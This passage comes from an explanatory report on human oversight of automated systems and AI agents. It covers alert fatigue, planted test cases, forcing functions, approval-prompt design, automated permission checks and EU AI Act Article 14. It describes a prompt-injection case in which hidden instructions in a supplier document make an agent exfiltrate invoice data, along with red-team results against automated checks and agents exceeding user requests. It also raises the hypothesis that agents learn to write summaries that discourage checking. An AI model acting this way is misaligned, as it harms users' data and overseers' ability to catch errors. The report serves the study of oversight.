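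No analysts took part in the study, and most of the alerts came from simulated networks where attacks were far more common than in a real SOC. In the invented centre with 50,000 alerts and five attacks a day, the top tenth of a perfect ranking would still contain 5,000 alerts, of which one in 1,000 would be real. Analysts would have much less to read but could still become habituated to harmless alerts.

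Centres that have adopted risk-based alerting report large improvements, and one reports cutting its alerts by 80%. But a lower count does not show whether any of the missing alerts were for real attacks. Hospitals have the same problem when they reduce bedside monitor alarms, because staff can easily count alarms but rarely see a patient harmed by a missing one.

### Rest and planted attacks

The best evidence for breaks is still Mackworth's finding that watchers recovered completely after half an hour's rest. Sawyer and colleagues recommended 30-minute shifts for network monitoring but did not test them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people who supervise AI agents have enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long-running supervision with others. They based these proposals on earlier research and did not test them.

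If an analyst watches a screen for half an hour and then rests for half an hour, the centre needs two people for every screen. This rotation costs less if the analyst can do other useful work instead of resting. Limiting the length of shifts leads to more handovers, when a colleague may forget to mention something. Hospital trials of shorter shifts for junior doctors have had mixed results, partly because the doctors sometimes had more patients to look after in the time they had.

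Planted threats or errors can show whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Airport scanners can insert pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Because the errors are known in advance, this can measure how often reviewers miss them, which approval logs can't.

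Measuring one person's miss rate takes many planted attacks. If an analyst gets one a week and misses 30% of them, her measured rate after 50 weeks could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. Pooling results from ten such analysts reduces the margin to about four points. Planted attacks are therefore better for comparing working conditions than for judging individuals.

Planted cases might improve detection, but they might also increase false alarms. Bursts of frequent targets did both when people searched for rare targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. In a security operations center (SOC), analysts would spend time on the extra false alarms and on investigating attacks that never happened. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. An analyst who expects to be punished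 for a miss may protect herself by escalating everything.

### Training people to speak up

Airlines developed crew resource management after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had noticed a problem but the captain did not act on it. The training teaches junior crew members to state concerns clearly and captains to invite and respond to them. A SOC could teach the same skills to first-line analysts and the people they escalate to.

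Such training could change what people say they would do, what they do, or how much harm results. A questionnaire measures only what they say. An analyst may sincerely say after a course that she would challenge a superior, then say nothing when he is irritated and an attack is under way. Evaluations of the airline training have produced better evidence about attitudes and behaviour in simulators than about accidents, which are too rare to compare easily.

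Harm would be hard to measure in SOCs too. Suppose staff silence leads to two serious incidents a year at a typical SOC, and training halves that number. Researchers would need to spend a year observing about 24 SOCs with the training and 24 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Behaviour is easier to test. Researchers could train a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts, then put everyone through a simulated incident in which an actor playing the senior analyst dismisses a real alert. They would count how many people object. The test should also include cases where the senior analyst is right, because training that makes people object to everything would waste the centre's time without improving anyone's judgement.

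A blameless review is meant to get the same information after an incident. The team reconstructs what happened without punishing anyone for an honest mistake, so people have less reason to hide what they saw. Counting reported mistakes can be a misleading way to evaluate these reviews, as Edmondson's hospital study showed.

Even a real increase in openness does not show that harm has fallen, because a team can discuss a failure frankly and never fix its cause. To find out whether the reviews help, researchers would have to compare teams with and without them and check whether the same kind of failure happened again. Each review also takes several people a few hours, which a small SOC may have to take from the time it spends on alerts.

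### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested both, with an explanation, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

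In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
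| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who worked alone. When Buçinca and colleagues looked at the whole decision, including the replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion was not significantly better than waiting for it or clicking to see it.

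Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people less likely to follow good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly on about 67% of meals with forcing and 72% without it. If that small difference is real, the value of forcing depends on how often the AI is wrong. Forcing would leave accuracy roughly unchanged at an error rate of 25%, but would lower it by almost four percentage points at an error rate of 5%.

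Forcing also had drawbacks for users, who rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were slightly less keen to use them often, but this difference was not significant. A clearer sign of dislike is that people tended to prefer and trust a system more when they did worse on the cases it got wrong. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing than others did.

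Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 people in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the steps reduced the bias that came from the AI's recommendations.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions, which are meant to make people think critically about an LLM's output. They gave 214 people a plan and a draft from GPT-4o for each of five writing tasks, and planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

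People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore supports asking about assumptions over asking what-if questions, but is weak evidence that either is better than asking nothing. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so their ratings would have been a poor way to choose between the two methods.

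Mitchell and colleagues propose similar questions for people who approve an AI agent's actions. At high-stakes moments, the system would ask a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" and the user would have to answer before continuing. This would take little time if it happened rarely. But the proposal still needs a trial, and a tired user could get used to typing "looks fine" without thinking, as she did with clicking "approve".

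### Showing what an approval would do

Thinking harder does not help if the approval prompt leaves out the important facts. Suppose a user asks an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv` and ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

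*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting requests like this. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, presented in one of the four ways. In the table's d' values, a hit is a refused unsafe request and a false alarm is a refused harmless one.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d' |
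|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

With more information, people became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and somewhat readier to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last version reorganised the facts without adding any, for example by stating that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with this version than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

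Participants took twice as long to make each decision with the last version as with the short description, which would add about 14 minutes over 50 requests. They also rated the work as much more demanding. Half of the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to make the effort. But a programmer who sees one dangerous request in a thousand may soon stop reading the extra text.

The statement of consequences also has to be accurate. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If the software misses a violation, the user sees no warning and may be more confident than she would be with a bare prompt.

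### Should people approve routine actions?

Some companies have concluded that people should approve far fewer actions. Anthropic made its automated check the default in Claude Code after the check blocked far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. In October 2026 it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on several plans.

Anthropic also cites tests by outside companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the check. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, which is about two in 2,160 if each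 of the three faced every attempt. Because the models resisted nearly every attempt on their own, the hijacking test shows very little about what the check adds.

Amazon's argument relies more on experience. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, says that people asked to repeatedly approve actions start well but soon do a poor job. Amazon instead limits what each agent can do and records who deployed it, so that person remains responsible for any damage. Brandwine gives no figures for how well this works.

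Frequent approvals are also expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Users may also turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage and similar problems, and in 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

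Critics reply that fewer prompts shift the user's trust from the agent to a classifier, which also makes mistakes. A user who no longer sees routine actions may not know why the classifier let one through. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who stop doing a task lose the skill to judge it. They want reviewers to do the work regularly without AI, which takes up some of the time that automation saved. The colonoscopy studies give this concern some support, but their results conflict on whether unaided performance falls.

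Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and the agents learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. The argument is hypothetical, and it applies to careless approvals as much as to automated ones. It could even be a reason to ask people less often, if they then gave each request more thought.

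The best evidence for keeping people involved comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from the published figures, people who approved each action blocked about 60% of those seven, automated review blocked about 54%, and people who had written standing rules blocked about 40%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but people who approved each action clearly did not do much worse than automated review.

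Standing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most of the decisions the rules were supposed to settle.

These results look very different from Anthropic's, but the two groups were in different situations. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many routine ones, while more than a third of the actions in the simulated day deserved refusal. The simulated day was also too short for much fatigue or habituation to develop. People may therefore review requests reasonably well when requests are few and often worth refusing, but poorly when nearly all are harmless.

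Several companies already try to reserve human attention for the cases that most need it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argues that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person, and OpenAI's Operator agent required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The disagreement is therefore mostly about routine actions and whether software can identify them. If the software labels a dangerous action as routine, even an attentive reviewer will never see it.

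### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse the output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

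The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. They will probably not apply to many SOC tools, because the Act does not treat components used only for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

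Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to change what people do. Training on both kinds of error led the students in Skitka's study to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid did not flag. A 20-hour course on AI also did not prevent automation bias among the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

An overseer who knows she tends to trust the machine too much still has the same queue, deadline and opaque output. Knowing about the bias does not help her identify which answers are wrong, and if she compensates by distrusting all of them, she will reject good advice. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules on oversight contain little about whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision.

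Giving overseers the authority to override the system could matter more than making them aware of automation bias, provided that they don't expect to be blamed for overriding it. An organisation could test both by planting wrong recommendations and recording whether overseers notice them and whether they then overrule the system. Course attendance records don't measure either of these.
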